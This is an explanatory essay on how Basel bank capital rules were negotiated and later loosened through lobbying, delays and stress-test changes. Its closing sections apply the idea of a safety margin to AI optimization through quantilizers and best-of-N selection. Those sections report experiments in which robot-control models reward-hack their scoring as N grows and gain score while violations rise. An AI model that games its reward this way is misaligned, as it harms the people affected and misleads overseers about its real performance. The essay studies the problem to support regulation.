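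Smaller banks could choose between the two standard calculations, and would naturally choose whichever gave them the lower requirement. The proposal limits this by making banks that pick the more detailed version also count unrealized gains and losses on some of their bonds in their capital. The rules were still not final on 1 December, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

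## How the rules were agreed and how they were weakened

The capital rules that awaited a vote at the Federal Reserve in December 2026 are the last part of an agreement that began in the 1980s, when American and British regulators wanted to stop Japanese banks from competing with less capital. The agreement has lasted almost forty years, but governments have often applied it late or only in part. The United States pushed hardest for it and has loosened its own rules several times since 2018.

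### A pact among competitors

In August 1982 Mexico could no longer repay its foreign debts, and other Latin American governments soon had the same trouble. The International Monetary Fund lent to them and asked its member countries for more funds. Many members of the US Congress saw this as a rescue of the American banks that had made the loans, and demanded stricter supervision in exchange. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 required American regulators to set minimum capital levels. It also required them to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks, because American bankers had complained that a purely national rule would shift business to foreign banks.

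Japanese banks were the main worry. The large ones often reported capital below 3% of their assets, while American regulators required 5.5% from 1985, though they defined capital somewhat more broadly. Bankers assumed that equity cost 7 percentage points more than debt. On that assumption, a Japanese bank with 2.5 points less capital could charge about 18 basis points less for the same loan. Kashyap and colleagues thought that a disadvantage of 20 basis points could lose a bank most of its lending to large companies. Japan also had high savings, low interest rates and a rising currency, so its banks would probably have grown abroad under any capital rule.

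Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked the Group of Ten's central bank governors in 1984 to work towards a common standard. The talks went slowly because each country counted different things as capital. In January 1987 the American and British authorities published their own joint standard without waiting for the others. Any bank that wanted to expand in New York or London, where Japanese banks did much of their foreign business, needed their permission. The other members did not want two countries to write the rules for everyone. Japan reached an agreement with them within the year, and the whole Basel Committee published a proposal in December 1987.

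Each country won at least one concession, and Japan's main one let its banks count 45% of the unrealized gains on their shares in other companies as lower-quality capital. Suppose a Japanese bank had risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 500, ordinary capital of 22, and shares bought for 10 and now worth 50. It could count 18 of the gain of 40, which brought its capital to 40, exactly the required 8%. If share prices then halved, the gain fell to 15, the bank could count less than 7, and its ratio dropped to about 5.8%, even if none of its loans went bad. Japanese share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and 1992.

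Political scientists disagree about how far safety was the motive. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted to please voters with stricter rules and make foreign banks share the cost. If so, the early results were disappointing. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, followed the share prices of 57 banks around 21 announcements leading to the accord. Shareholders of the Japanese banks gained about 32% in total, and he concluded that the accord had not removed those banks' advantage. Part of the gain may reflect other good news in a booming Tokyo market, but investors clearly did not expect the rules to hurt these banks.

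The rules constrained Japanese banks once share prices fell. Peek and Rosengren (1997), in *The International Transmission of Financial Shocks*, found that Japanese banks' American branches cut their lending when the parent bank's capital ratio dropped. The accord thus eventually limited Japanese competition, but it did so in a slump, when losing a lender hurt borrowers most.

### What keeps countries in the agreement

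The Basel Committee cannot fine or sue a member, so it relies partly on peer review to get countries to comply. Since 2012, teams of officials from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the Basel text and published a grade, from "compliant" down to "non-compliant". A poor grade embarrasses officials and shows foreign supervisors where a country's rules are weak, but it carries no penalty. In December 2014 the European Union received the second-worst grade, "materially non-compliant", partly because it had exempted banks from a capital charge on derivatives with ordinary companies, and it kept the exemption afterwards.

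Reviewers also see the written rules more easily than the way national supervisors apply them. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, a second paper by Gropp, Mosk and colleagues on the European capital exercise of 2011, found that banks required to reach 9% used leeway in the definitions of capital to report higher ratios without a matching rise in book equity. They did this most in countries where lending was likely to shrink. Gropp and colleagues infer that national supervisors allowed it to protect their own economies, although the banks there may have been more desperate.

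Access to foreign markets is a stronger incentive. Since 1991, American law has required the Federal Reserve to consider how a foreign bank is supervised in its home country before the bank may open a branch. European banks get favourable risk weights on some foreign lending only if the European Commission has judged the other country's rules equivalent to the EU's. Barr (2026) argues in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* that the United States should adopt the last part of Basel III partly so that foreign regulators see American banks as subject to sufficiently strong standards.

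More than a hundred countries copied Basel I, although only about a dozen had negotiated it, which suggests that their banks wanted the recognition. The threat of exclusion is much harder to use against a large member. No European authority is likely to shut out JPMorgan over an American trading-risk rule that is too lenient, because European companies and governments use the bank.

### Delays in one country and the next

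Authorities can weaken a requirement by recalibrating a risk weight or coefficient, exempting some banks, delaying the start, or changing the procedure supervisors use to set and enforce the numbers.

Delay spreads easily from one country to another, because a government that goes first puts its own banks at a disadvantage until the others follow. The British authorities planned to apply the 2017 package in January 2025, then moved the date to July 2025 and later to January 2026. In January 2025 they delayed it again, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans and competitiveness. The European Commission postponed the trading rules twice, for much the same reason. Canada had moved early and raised its output floor to 67.5%, but in February 2025 its regulator put further increases on hold until it could see what others would do.

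Each of these decisions made sense on its own, but together they left several governments waiting in 2025 for the United States, which had proposed the strictest national version of the accord in 2023 and then abandoned it.

Switzerland moved to tighten its rules after Credit Suisse failed. Swiss rules have let a parent bank fund part of its stake in a foreign subsidiary with debt. Suppose a parent pays for a subsidiary's equity of 20 with 12 of its shareholders' money and 8 of borrowing. Both banks report healthy capital ratios, but if the subsidiary becomes worthless, the parent loses 20 with only 12 of capital behind the investment. Credit Suisse had this problem in its last months, because selling a foreign business for less than its value in the accounts would have reduced the parent's capital.

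In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that a parent bank fund its stakes in foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own capital. It estimated that UBS, by then the country's only global bank, would need up to $26 billion more common equity, phased in over several years. UBS objected that no other financial centre required as much and that it would lose ground to foreign rivals. It may be right about its competitors, but its assets are nearly twice Switzerland's annual output, so its failure would cost Swiss taxpayers far more, relative to their income, than the failure of any one American bank would cost Americans. The Basel standard is only a minimum, and each country judges how much extra protection it needs.

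### The exemptions of 2018 and 2019

After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter supervision to American banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained that the threshold covered firms that only took deposits and lent to local businesses. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate Banking Committee in 2015 to raise the threshold, citing his bank's low risk.

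Congress weakened the rules in May 2018 with the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which some Democrats supported. The act raised the asset threshold for the stricter rules to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve to decide which of them should still apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In October 2019 the regulators sorted large banks into four categories. Most banks in the lowest category no longer had to meet a liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), and they faced the Federal Reserve's stress test every two years instead of every year. Banks in the two lower categories could also keep leaving unrealized losses on many of their bonds out of their capital.

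The case for this was reasonable. A regional bank's failure does less damage than Citigroup's, and much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a bank's size, so it weighs more on smaller banks. The Federal Reserve estimated that the 2019 rules would lower required capital at the affected group of banks by less than 1% and required liquid assets by about 2%. These small averages included the largest banks, whose rules hardly changed, so they were a poor guide to the effect on the few banks that were freed from a requirement altogether, including Silicon Valley Bank.

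Regulators are now considering raising the threshold again. Bautzer (2026), in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, reported in June that banks hoped regulators would tie the triggers for stricter rules to economic growth. In December Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve was preparing to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). She said some of these had not changed in four decades, and that this hurt small banks most.

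Indexing the thresholds to economic growth is defensible in principle, because a bank that only keeps pace with the economy does not become more dangerous to it. But the choice of starting year matters more. Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion between 2010 and 2018, while the American economy grew by less than 40% in dollar terms. Indexing from 2018 would keep that increase and raise the threshold further, to roughly $370 billion today.

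### The campaign against the 2023 proposal

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators published their proposal for implementing the 2017 Basel package. It would have raised required common equity (CET1) by 16% on average and by about 19% for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by four votes to two, with Governor Michelle Bowman among those opposed.

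The industry did much more than send the usual technical letters. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, ran a website and television advertisements against the rules, some during American football games. In December 2023 the heads of eight large banks argued against the rules in the Senate. The lobby also hired Eugene Scalia, a lawyer known for getting financial regulations overturned in court, and so warned regulators that it might sue.

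Most of the comment letters were hostile, and many came from outside banking. Civil rights groups feared that higher weights on mortgages with small down payments would hurt Black home buyers. Wind and solar developers objected to a rule that would have quadrupled the risk weight on a common way of financing their projects. Several of these objections were sound, because the regulators had made some of the Basel weights stricter without showing that the extra strictness matched extra risk. The letters also helped the banks by giving them allies with better public reputations.

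In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that he expected "broad and material changes". In September Michael Barr, then in charge of supervision, described a new version that would raise capital requirements by about 9% for the systemically important banks, with lower weights for mortgages and renewable energy projects and relief from most of the package for banks below $250 billion. The agencies never published it as a formal proposal. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Barr gave up the supervision post the following February but remained a governor, and Bowman took over in June 2025.

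The campaign had therefore halved the planned increase before the election. Some of that reduction corrected mistakes, so lobbying does not account for all of it. But the accompanying delay mattered more than any single concession, because the rule was still unfinished when officials who had opposed it from the start took over.

### The leverage ratio cut of November 2025

The new leadership began with the leverage ratio. Since 2018, systemically important American banks had needed Tier 1 capital equal to 5% of total exposure across the whole group and 6% in their main banking subsidiaries. The final rule of November 2025 replaced both requirements with 3% plus half of the group's international G-SIB surcharge, and capped the added amount at one percentage point for the subsidiaries. For every $1,000 of exposure, a subsidiary whose parent is in the lowest surcharge bracket needs $35 of Tier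 1 capital instead of $60.

Supporters of the change wanted to encourage banks to trade US government bonds. The market for these bonds had seized up in March 2020, and a binding leverage ratio discourages banks from owning safe assets. Federal Reserve staff also describe the change as restoring the ratio's role as a backstop.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, doubts that the change will help. The groups' securities firms do most of the trading in these bonds, while most of the reduction applies to the groups' banks. He expects banks to use the extra room for buybacks or more profitable business, leaving little for when the market next comes under stress. He also objects that the public had no chance to comment on the one-point cap.

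The leverage cut lowered required Tier 1 capital by $219 billion, or 28%, in the banking subsidiaries, but by only $13 billion, or 1.4%, for the groups as a whole. The group figure is small because the risk-based requirement was already higher than the leverage requirement for most groups, and it stayed in place. Barr warned that the leverage cut would have larger effects if regulators then lowered the risk-based requirement.

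Suppose a banking group must meet a leverage requirement of 50 and a risk-based requirement of 51, so it needs 51. Cutting the leverage requirement to 42 changes nothing at first. But if regulators later cut the risk-based requirement by 5%, the total falls to 48.5, whereas the old leverage requirement would have kept it at 50. The first cut more than doubles the effect of the second. Regulators who estimate each change separately will miss this, and the order in which they make the changes can make the combined effect look smaller than it is.

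### The proposals of March 2026

In March 2026 the regulators replaced the 2023 proposal with three new ones. The first would apply the rest of Basel III to the largest banks. The staff estimate that it would raise these banks' CET1 requirement slightly, because higher requirements for trading outweigh lower ones for lending. The second would lower the G-SIB surcharge, and the third would lower risk weights for other banks.

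| Date | Plan | Change in the largest banks' requirement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Proposal for the last part of Basel III | +19% |
| September 2024 | Barr's revised plan | +9% |
| March 2026 | Basel III part alone | +1.4% |
| March 2026 | With the new G-SIB surcharge | −2.4% |
| March 2026 | With the stress-test changes as well | −4.8% |
| March 2026 | With the leverage ratio cut as well (Tier 1) | −6.0% |

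The categories of banks differ a little between rows, but smaller banks would clearly get proportionally larger cuts. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the requirement would fall by 7.8% for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. For larger banks outside the largest group, lower risk weights would cut the requirement by 6.1%, but counting unrealized gains and losses on bonds would add back 3.1%. That second change, phased in over five years, would close the gap that hid Silicon Valley Bank's losses. Barr supports it, but he objects that the rest of the third proposal copies the parts of the large-bank rules that lower risk weights and mostly leaves out the parts that raise them.

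### The case for lower requirements

Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, accepts that the reforms after 2008 were necessary but argues that regulators set some requirements too high for low-risk activities, which constrained credit. She also argues that requirements overlap. For instance, a bank's trading portfolio adds to its risk-weighted assets, and the stress test then projects losses on the same portfolio and adds them to the bank's buffer. The combined requirement could therefore be too high even if each rule is reasonable on its own.

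Staff expect the higher Basel III charges for trading and operational risk to roughly offset the lower losses projected for those risks in the stress test. Barr calculates that the combined changes for trading risk would lower the largest banks' requirements by 5.8%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the staff's estimate that the stress-test changes for both risks amount to 4.3%, and his statement does not show the calculation.

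The argument about the surcharge is over whether it should rise when a bank grows in line with the economy. American regulators calculate a bank's score in two ways and apply the higher surcharge. The international method measures the bank's share of worldwide totals, while the American method multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients. Under the American method, the score of a bank that grows by 5% a year along with the economy rises by more than 60% in ten years. The proposal would cut the coefficients once and then adjust them every year for growth and inflation. Powell (2026) supported this in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* because it would let banks grow in line with the economy without a rising surcharge.

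Barr agrees that the framework could be refined, and he supports basing the score on averages over the year. He objects to the one-time cut, which staff designed to reverse the American scores' drift from the international ones since 2019. In his view, regulators introduced two methods because they measure different things, so a gap between them is no evidence that the stricter one is wrong. Annual indexing seems justified to the extent that the damage from a bank's failure depends on the bank's size relative to the economy. The justification for the one-time cut is weaker because it treats the more lenient measure as the standard.

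Staff also compare the proposed requirements with an estimate of what they would have been without the rule changes after 2019, the fixed coefficients, and new accounting for expected loan losses. The cut looks like the removal of an accidental increase when compared with that estimate, a reversal when compared with the 2023 proposal, and a moderate reduction when compared with the present rules. The right comparison depends on whether requirements before 2019 were adequate, and the cost–benefit studies discussed earlier give little reason to think they were too high.

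### The race to the bottom

Barr counts more than 20 material places where the March proposals are weaker than the Basel text, and fears that other countries will follow. His main example concerns banks' own models for trading risk. Suppose two banks had only trading businesses, and the standard calculation gave each of them RWA of 100, while the first bank's own model produced 50 and the second's produced 130. Under the Basel text, the first bank would have to use 72.5 and the second 130. Under the American proposal, the standard calculation would be a ceiling instead of a floor, so the first bank could use 50 and the second would use 100.

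Bowman replies that regulators should ask whether each choice is reasonable for the United States, and that the Basel Committee itself allows members to adapt its rules to their laws. Her most effective example is a change that makes the proposal stricter than the Basel rules. It abolishes internal models for credit risk, so American banks must calculate higher charges on loans than their foreign competitors do. Barr's count of 20 leaves out stricter departures like this one, and it gives a small technical change the same weight as the missing floor.

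But her test cannot hold an international agreement together. Every member can find a reasonable domestic justification for every exception it wants, as the governments that delayed their own rules did. An exception that is harmless in one country gives banks in other countries an argument for the same treatment. The British and European delays show that this was already happening before March 2026, so the race Barr describes had begun under both administrations.

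A year earlier, the American Bankers Association, the Financial Services Forum and 14 other business groups had jointly asked for changes to the Basel package, the G-SIB surcharge, the stress tests and the leverage ratio, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Regulators have since adopted or proposed changes to all four. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) shows that the plans also have support among think tanks that favour lighter regulation.

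### Weakening the stress test by procedure

Changes to procedure are the hardest to see because they don't immediately change any ratio. Bank groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it had to publish its stress-test scenarios for comment, as it would any other rule. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reported that the suit came soon after the Federal Reserve had promised to change the tests, which it attributed partly to recent developments in administrative law.

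The banks had a good legal and practical argument. A stress test can add billions of dollars to a bank's requirement, and a bank that must raise the money has an interest in knowing how officials arrived at the figure. But a bank that knows the models can adapt to them. Suppose the model assumes that loans on office buildings lose 10% in a recession and loans on hotels lose 6%, when the true risks are the same. A bank that has seen the model can replace office loans with hotel loans and lower its required buffer without becoming any safer.

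In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to leave the stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models revised after public comment. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented. He had opposed opening the models to comment because he thought it would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the frozen buffers as proof. Because of the freeze, the 2026 test, which examined the banks' current risks, had no effect on their buffers. This did not favour every bank, because those whose risks had fallen since the last calculation had to wait for lower buffers.

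The board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public may now comment each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 the buffer will reflect the average of the last two tests. Suppose a bank's projected loss rises from 2.5% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5% because it has taken more risk. Its buffer would rise by two points in the first year under the old method, but by one point in each of two years under the new one. The same delay applies when a bank becomes safer.

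Under one stricter change, banks with large trading books will face two market shocks a year, and the Federal Reserve will use whichever causes the greater loss, according to TNOnline's Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without materially changing the total. Whether the total changes materially depends on what counts as material, since its staff had estimated in March that the stress-test changes would lower the largest banks' requirement by a net 2.4%, or roughly $20 billion.

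Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, warned that they would seriously weaken the test. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. Appel thinks the exercise is becoming hollow, and that supervisors should stop using it to set requirements and instead use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses. That would keep banks from preparing for a known test, but a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's requirement.

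Supervisors also have less capacity than before. Barr says that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, a loss that capital ratios do not measure.

### Rivals within the industry

Large banks agree that requirements should fall, but they disagree about whose should fall most. They took their remaining requests to the Federal Reserve in June, as the comment period closed, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). One request concerned credit lines that a bank may cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. Banks need no capital for these lines today, but the proposal would count 10% of the unused amount as a loan. With a risk weight of 75% and a capital ratio of 8%, an unused limit of $10,000 would need $60 of capital. Banks warn that the change might lead them to offer less credit. Regulators doubt that banks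 would cancel millions of cards in a crisis, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site.

The sharper dispute concerns short-term wholesale funding, the money that banks borrow from other financial firms for days or weeks. This funding raises a bank's surcharge score, which currently measures it as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). For example, a bank with large deposits and a bank that mainly trades securities might each borrow 300 this way. If the first has RWA of 1,500 and the second has RWA of 500, their shares are 20% and 60%, so the second receives three times the score for this funding. The proposal would stop dividing by RWA and give both banks the same score for it.

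JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, which have huge deposit businesses, oppose this part of the plan. They argue that it unfairly penalizes diversified firms that get only a small share of their money from wholesale funding. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley stand to gain from the change. The argument for it is that a forced sale of 300 in assets does the same damage to the market whichever bank makes it. The second argument is stronger because the surcharge is meant to reflect harm to others.

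Barr criticizes the proposed change to a different part of the same formula. The Federal Reserve had intended wholesale funding to make up 20% of the total score, but it made up about 30% because banks relied on it more than officials expected. The proposal would bring it back to 20%. Barr concludes instead that the problem was bigger than the Federal Reserve had believed. He adds that the banks' wholesale funding grew from about 30% of RWA in 2016 to 40% in 2024.

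A split like this can help regulators, because each side has reason to expose the other's self-serving arguments. It can also lower the total requirement if officials settle the dispute by making concessions to both sides.

### The lawsuit over private meetings

Better Markets has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman, accusing her of meeting secretly with the heads of large Wall Street banks to manipulate the capital proposals. The Federal Reserve and Bowman asked the judge to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 17 November 2026).

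No court has ruled on the accusation. Regulators routinely meet the firms they regulate, often for good reasons, and a meeting does not show that an official changed a rule in return. The Federal Reserve's defence is that the suit came too early, which leaves open what happened in the meetings. It may well be right, since courts generally review an agency's final decision, but this defence would no longer apply once the board adopted the rules.

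As of 2 December 2026 the board had not held the vote that Bowman expected by the end of the year. Portfolio reports that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text, and that they expected the board to settle the surcharge at the same time.

### What research finds about bank lobbying

When rules are weakened after a lobbying campaign, the campaign may not be the cause, since officials may already have agreed with the banks. Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2012) looked for more systematic evidence in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matching American lenders' lobbying reports with their mortgage lending before the financial crisis. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made loans that were larger relative to borrowers' incomes, sold a faster-growing share of them to investors, and expanded more quickly. In the areas where these lenders grew fastest, more borrowers later fell behind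 on their payments. The lobbying lenders' share prices also did worse during the main events of the crisis.

The pattern fits lenders that lobbied to keep rules loose so that they could take risks at other people's expense, but it also fits lenders that honestly believed house prices would keep rising and thought the rules unnecessary. The study cannot fully separate these explanations. Under either one, the firms that most needed stricter rules argued hardest for lighter ones.

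In a second paper, *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (2014), two of the three economists, Igan and Mishra, studied politicians' positions on financial bills between 1999 and 2006. Members of Congress were more likely to switch to favouring deregulation when the industry spent more on lobbying, and when its lobbyists had worked with them before. Because the study tracks changes in each politician's position, the result can't be explained just by banks supporting politicians who already agreed with them. Lobbyists may still have concentrated on members who were wavering.

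Lobbying also appears to affect enforcement. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that American regulators were about 45% less likely to take severe action against banks that lobbied. Those banks were riskier and less profitable than others, so better management does not explain the difference.

All three studies concern lobbying in general, and none measures its effect on a capital ratio. Together with the history since 2018, they make it likely that pressure from the banks explains part of the weakening. How much it explains is unknown, because the same years also brought elections, a long period without a major crisis, and some good arguments that particular rules were badly designed. Banks have reason to keep pushing for weaker rules, since a 4.8% cut is worth tens of billions of dollars to a few firms. The benefits of a safer system are spread over millions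 of people, who rarely comment on proposed rules.

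## What a required safety margin on AI optimization would look like

A capital requirement gives regulators a single number to set and others to debate, and a rule on AI optimization would need one too. Lost performance is the obvious candidate, but limiting it would not limit harm. The milder setting for the parcel company's software accepts any route within 5% of the fastest, so it would allow a route past a school at closing time, which might be only 3% slower. To check compliance, a regulator would also have to know the fastest route, which takes full optimization to find.

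### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which has a more useful number. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work, which appeared at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer takes an objective, a trusted reference distribution of actions, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions in the distribution by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

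For the parcel company, the reference could be the delivery plans its human dispatchers would draw up. Suppose there are 1,000 such plans for tomorrow, all equally likely, and the objective is to minimize driver-hours. With q = 0.1, the software chooses at random among the 100 fastest plans, and with q = 0.01 among the 10 fastest. With q = 1, it imitates the dispatchers. As q approaches zero, it always picks the fastest plan any dispatcher might produce.

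The random choice matters because nobody knows which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the plans to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but someone who searches hard for a particular quality might pick the rotten one every time.

Taylor proved a ceiling on the harm. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference produces action a, let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer does, and let h(a) be the harm from that action, which is never negative. Then:

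1. Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q for every action, because the quantilizer discards everything outside the best q and scales up the rest by 1/q.
2. Expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × h(a) ÷ q, which is the reference's expected harm divided by q.

On average, the software does at most 10 times as much harm as the dispatchers at q = 0.1, and at most 100 times as much at q = 0.01. The proof holds for any kind of harm, so nobody has to list what the objective leaves out. MIRI adds that no other method with the same limit on harm does better on the objective.

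MIRI also explains why a plain performance target is weaker. A system that only has to reach some level could do so by building a full optimizer and giving it the job. A quantilizer will rarely do this if such actions are rare in the reference distribution.

### The price of a larger q

If the results of the reference's actions follow a bell curve, the best fraction q of them average φ(z) ÷ q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cutoff for the best q and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

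| q | Ceiling on harm, as a multiple of the reference's | Average result, in standard deviations above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.37 |

If a rule raised q from 0.01 to 0.1, a company would lose 0.91 standard deviations and the ceiling would fall by nine-tenths. Raising q from 0.001 to 0.01 would lower the ceiling by the same proportion, but the company would lose only 0.70 standard deviations, so the loss is smallest for the first steps away from full optimization.

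Suppose the dispatchers' plans take 1,000 driver-hours a day on average, with a standard deviation of 30 hours, and an hour costs $40. The software's plans average 920 hours at q = 0.01 and 947 at q = 0.1. The rule therefore adds 27 driver-hours a day, which costs the company about $1,100. If driving makes up half the company's costs and its profit is 4% of revenue, it loses more than a third of that profit.

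The company could raise its prices by 1.4% instead. But its largest customers compare carriers on price, much as large companies compare banks, and would move to rivals whose software still ran at 0.01 or lower. If every carrier had to follow the rule, a $10 parcel would cost 14 cents more, and no carrier would gain an advantage.

The ceiling gives regulators a way to choose q. Suppose the dispatchers' plans do $20 of harm a day that the objective ignores, to tired drivers and to people living on the routes. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states a guarantee that subtracts the ceiling on hidden harm from the gain on the objective. For the parcel company it gives:

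| q | Saving over the dispatchers per day | Ceiling on harm | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $960 | $40 | $920 |
| 0.1 | $2,110 | $200 | $1,910 |
| 0.04 | $2,590 | $500 | $2,090 |
| 0.01 | $3,200 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| 0.001 | $4,040 | $20,000 | −$15,960 |

The company keeps the saving and other people bear the harm, so it prefers the bottom row. A regulator who counts both would choose a q of about 0.04. As with bank capital, a margin that is too small can be far worse than one that is too large.

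The table describes the worst case, in which all the harm comes from the fastest plans. If harmful plans are no more common among fast plans than slow ones, the software does $20 of harm a day at any q, and the rule has no benefit. The best q also depends on the dispatchers' own harm, which somebody has to estimate. If that harm were $200 a day instead of $20, the best q would be close to 0.3.

The loss in performance would also differ between industries. Roads and speed limits keep routes from getting much faster, so a bell curve may overstate a carrier's loss. In a distribution with a longer tail, such as the exponential, every tenfold rise in q lowers performance by 2.3 standard deviations. Firms that depend on rare, very large successes, such as drug developers, would therefore lose the most under a uniform q.

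### Who chooses the reference

*Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from. In a rule, the reference distribution would play the role that risk weights play in banking. The choice of distribution would determine how much a given q restrains a company, so companies would lobby over it.

If each carrier used its own dispatchers as the reference, the rule would favour carriers with careless ones. At q = 0.1, a company whose dispatchers do $50 of harm a day would have a ceiling of $500, while a company whose dispatchers do $10 would have a ceiling of $100. The careless dispatchers probably also produce some faster plans for the software to choose from. An industry-wide reference would remove this advantage, but a plan that is ordinary in a city may be reckless in a mountain village.

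A company could also raise the ceiling by updating its reference. Suppose it runs its software at q = 0.1 for a year and then proposes last year's plans as the new reference because they are more recent. The best tenth of those plans is the best hundredth of the dispatchers' plans, so the ceiling is now 100 times the dispatchers' harm. If the company updates the reference again the next year, the ceiling rises to 1,000 times, though the company has reported q = 0.1 throughout. To stop this, a regulator would have to fix the reference to decisions that people made without the software, and these become harder to find as the software spreads.

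A fixed reference would at least give inspectors something to test. Suppose dispatchers send vans through a hospital car park on 1% of days. By the first line of the proof, software running at q = 0.1 should do so on no more than about 10% of days, or 25 of 250 working days. If it does so on 90 days, either the reported q is wrong or there is a problem with the reference. The test resembles counting the days on which a bank's trading losses exceed its model's estimate. It only catches the kinds of plans that inspectors think to count.

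The ceiling gives little protection if the reference is dangerous. If one in 5,000 of the dispatchers' plans leads to a fatal accident, the ceiling at q = 0.01 is one in 50, which no regulator would accept. MIRI also notes that ordinary actions may have very good or very bad effects that roughly cancel out, as a trader's bets do. A quantilizer may then multiply the hidden losses without multiplying the hidden gains. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

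### One decision or many

The ceiling applies to a single decision, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when the same situation repeats. For example, suppose a shop's pricing software sets a new price every hour, picking each one from the best tenth of the prices a human manager would have set.

If each price causes harm separately, as when a customer pays too much for medicine, the day's expected harm is still at most 10 times the manager's. But some harm depends on the sequence of prices. For example, a particular pattern of price cuts and increases might train a competitor's software to treat undercutting as unprofitable, and both shops' customers would then pay more. The software can be up to 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely as the manager to set a given pair of prices, and up to 10²⁴ times as likely to set a given sequence of 24, which is too high to be a useful limit on this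 kind of harm.

The remedy is to treat the whole day as one decision and choose at random from the best tenth of complete daily sequences. This restores the ceiling of 10. But if the hours are independent, it also cuts the gain to about a fifth, from 42 standard deviations of an hour's result to 8.6.

A rule would therefore have to define a decision as well as set q, and the definition would affect a company's profits more than a tenfold change in q would. A company would argue for a definition that covers the shortest period. Basel's formula for loans sets a one-year horizon for every bank, and an AI rule would need to set a similar fixed period for each use.

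### Measured costs of optimizing less

The bell-curve calculation assumes that every improvement in the score is a real improvement. Experiments from 2026 suggest that past a certain point much of the improvement isn't real, so a limit on optimization would sacrifice less real improvement than the calculation implies.

Developers already use best-of-N, a close relative of the quantilizer. A model produces N candidate answers, a scoring program rates them, and the system uses the highest-rated one. A harmful answer is at most N times as likely as in a single try, so N corresponds to 1/q. For the same ceiling, best-of-N gains a little less than a quantilizer, 1.54 standard deviations at N = 10 compared with 1.75 at q = 0.1. But N is a whole number that a developer can log and an inspector can read. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a large N goes wrong because the scoring program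 is accurate only on typical answers, and the winning answer becomes less typical as N grows.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots by introducing several kinds of error into the scoring.

| Task | Change in N | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working safely around people | 30 to 75 | Safe completion fell from 82% to 70%, and violations rose from 10% to 18% |
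| Handing over a soda | 5 to 75 | Completion fell from 50% to 10%, with no violations |
| Placing a banana | 5 to 50 | Violations rose from 40% to 80%, although the robot always finished |

In the first of these tasks, a limit of N = 30 would have given up no true reward compared with N = 75, but a company that watched only the scores would not have noticed this. In a fourth task, placing a frying pan, the score of the chosen actions rose by 65% between N = 5 and N = 75, while their true reward fell from slightly positive to slightly negative.

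Several of these tasks were chosen because they showed the effect strongly, so we can't infer from the results how common it is. There was also no single safe value of N. In a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, performance dropped sharply between 30 and 50 and then partly recovered at 75.

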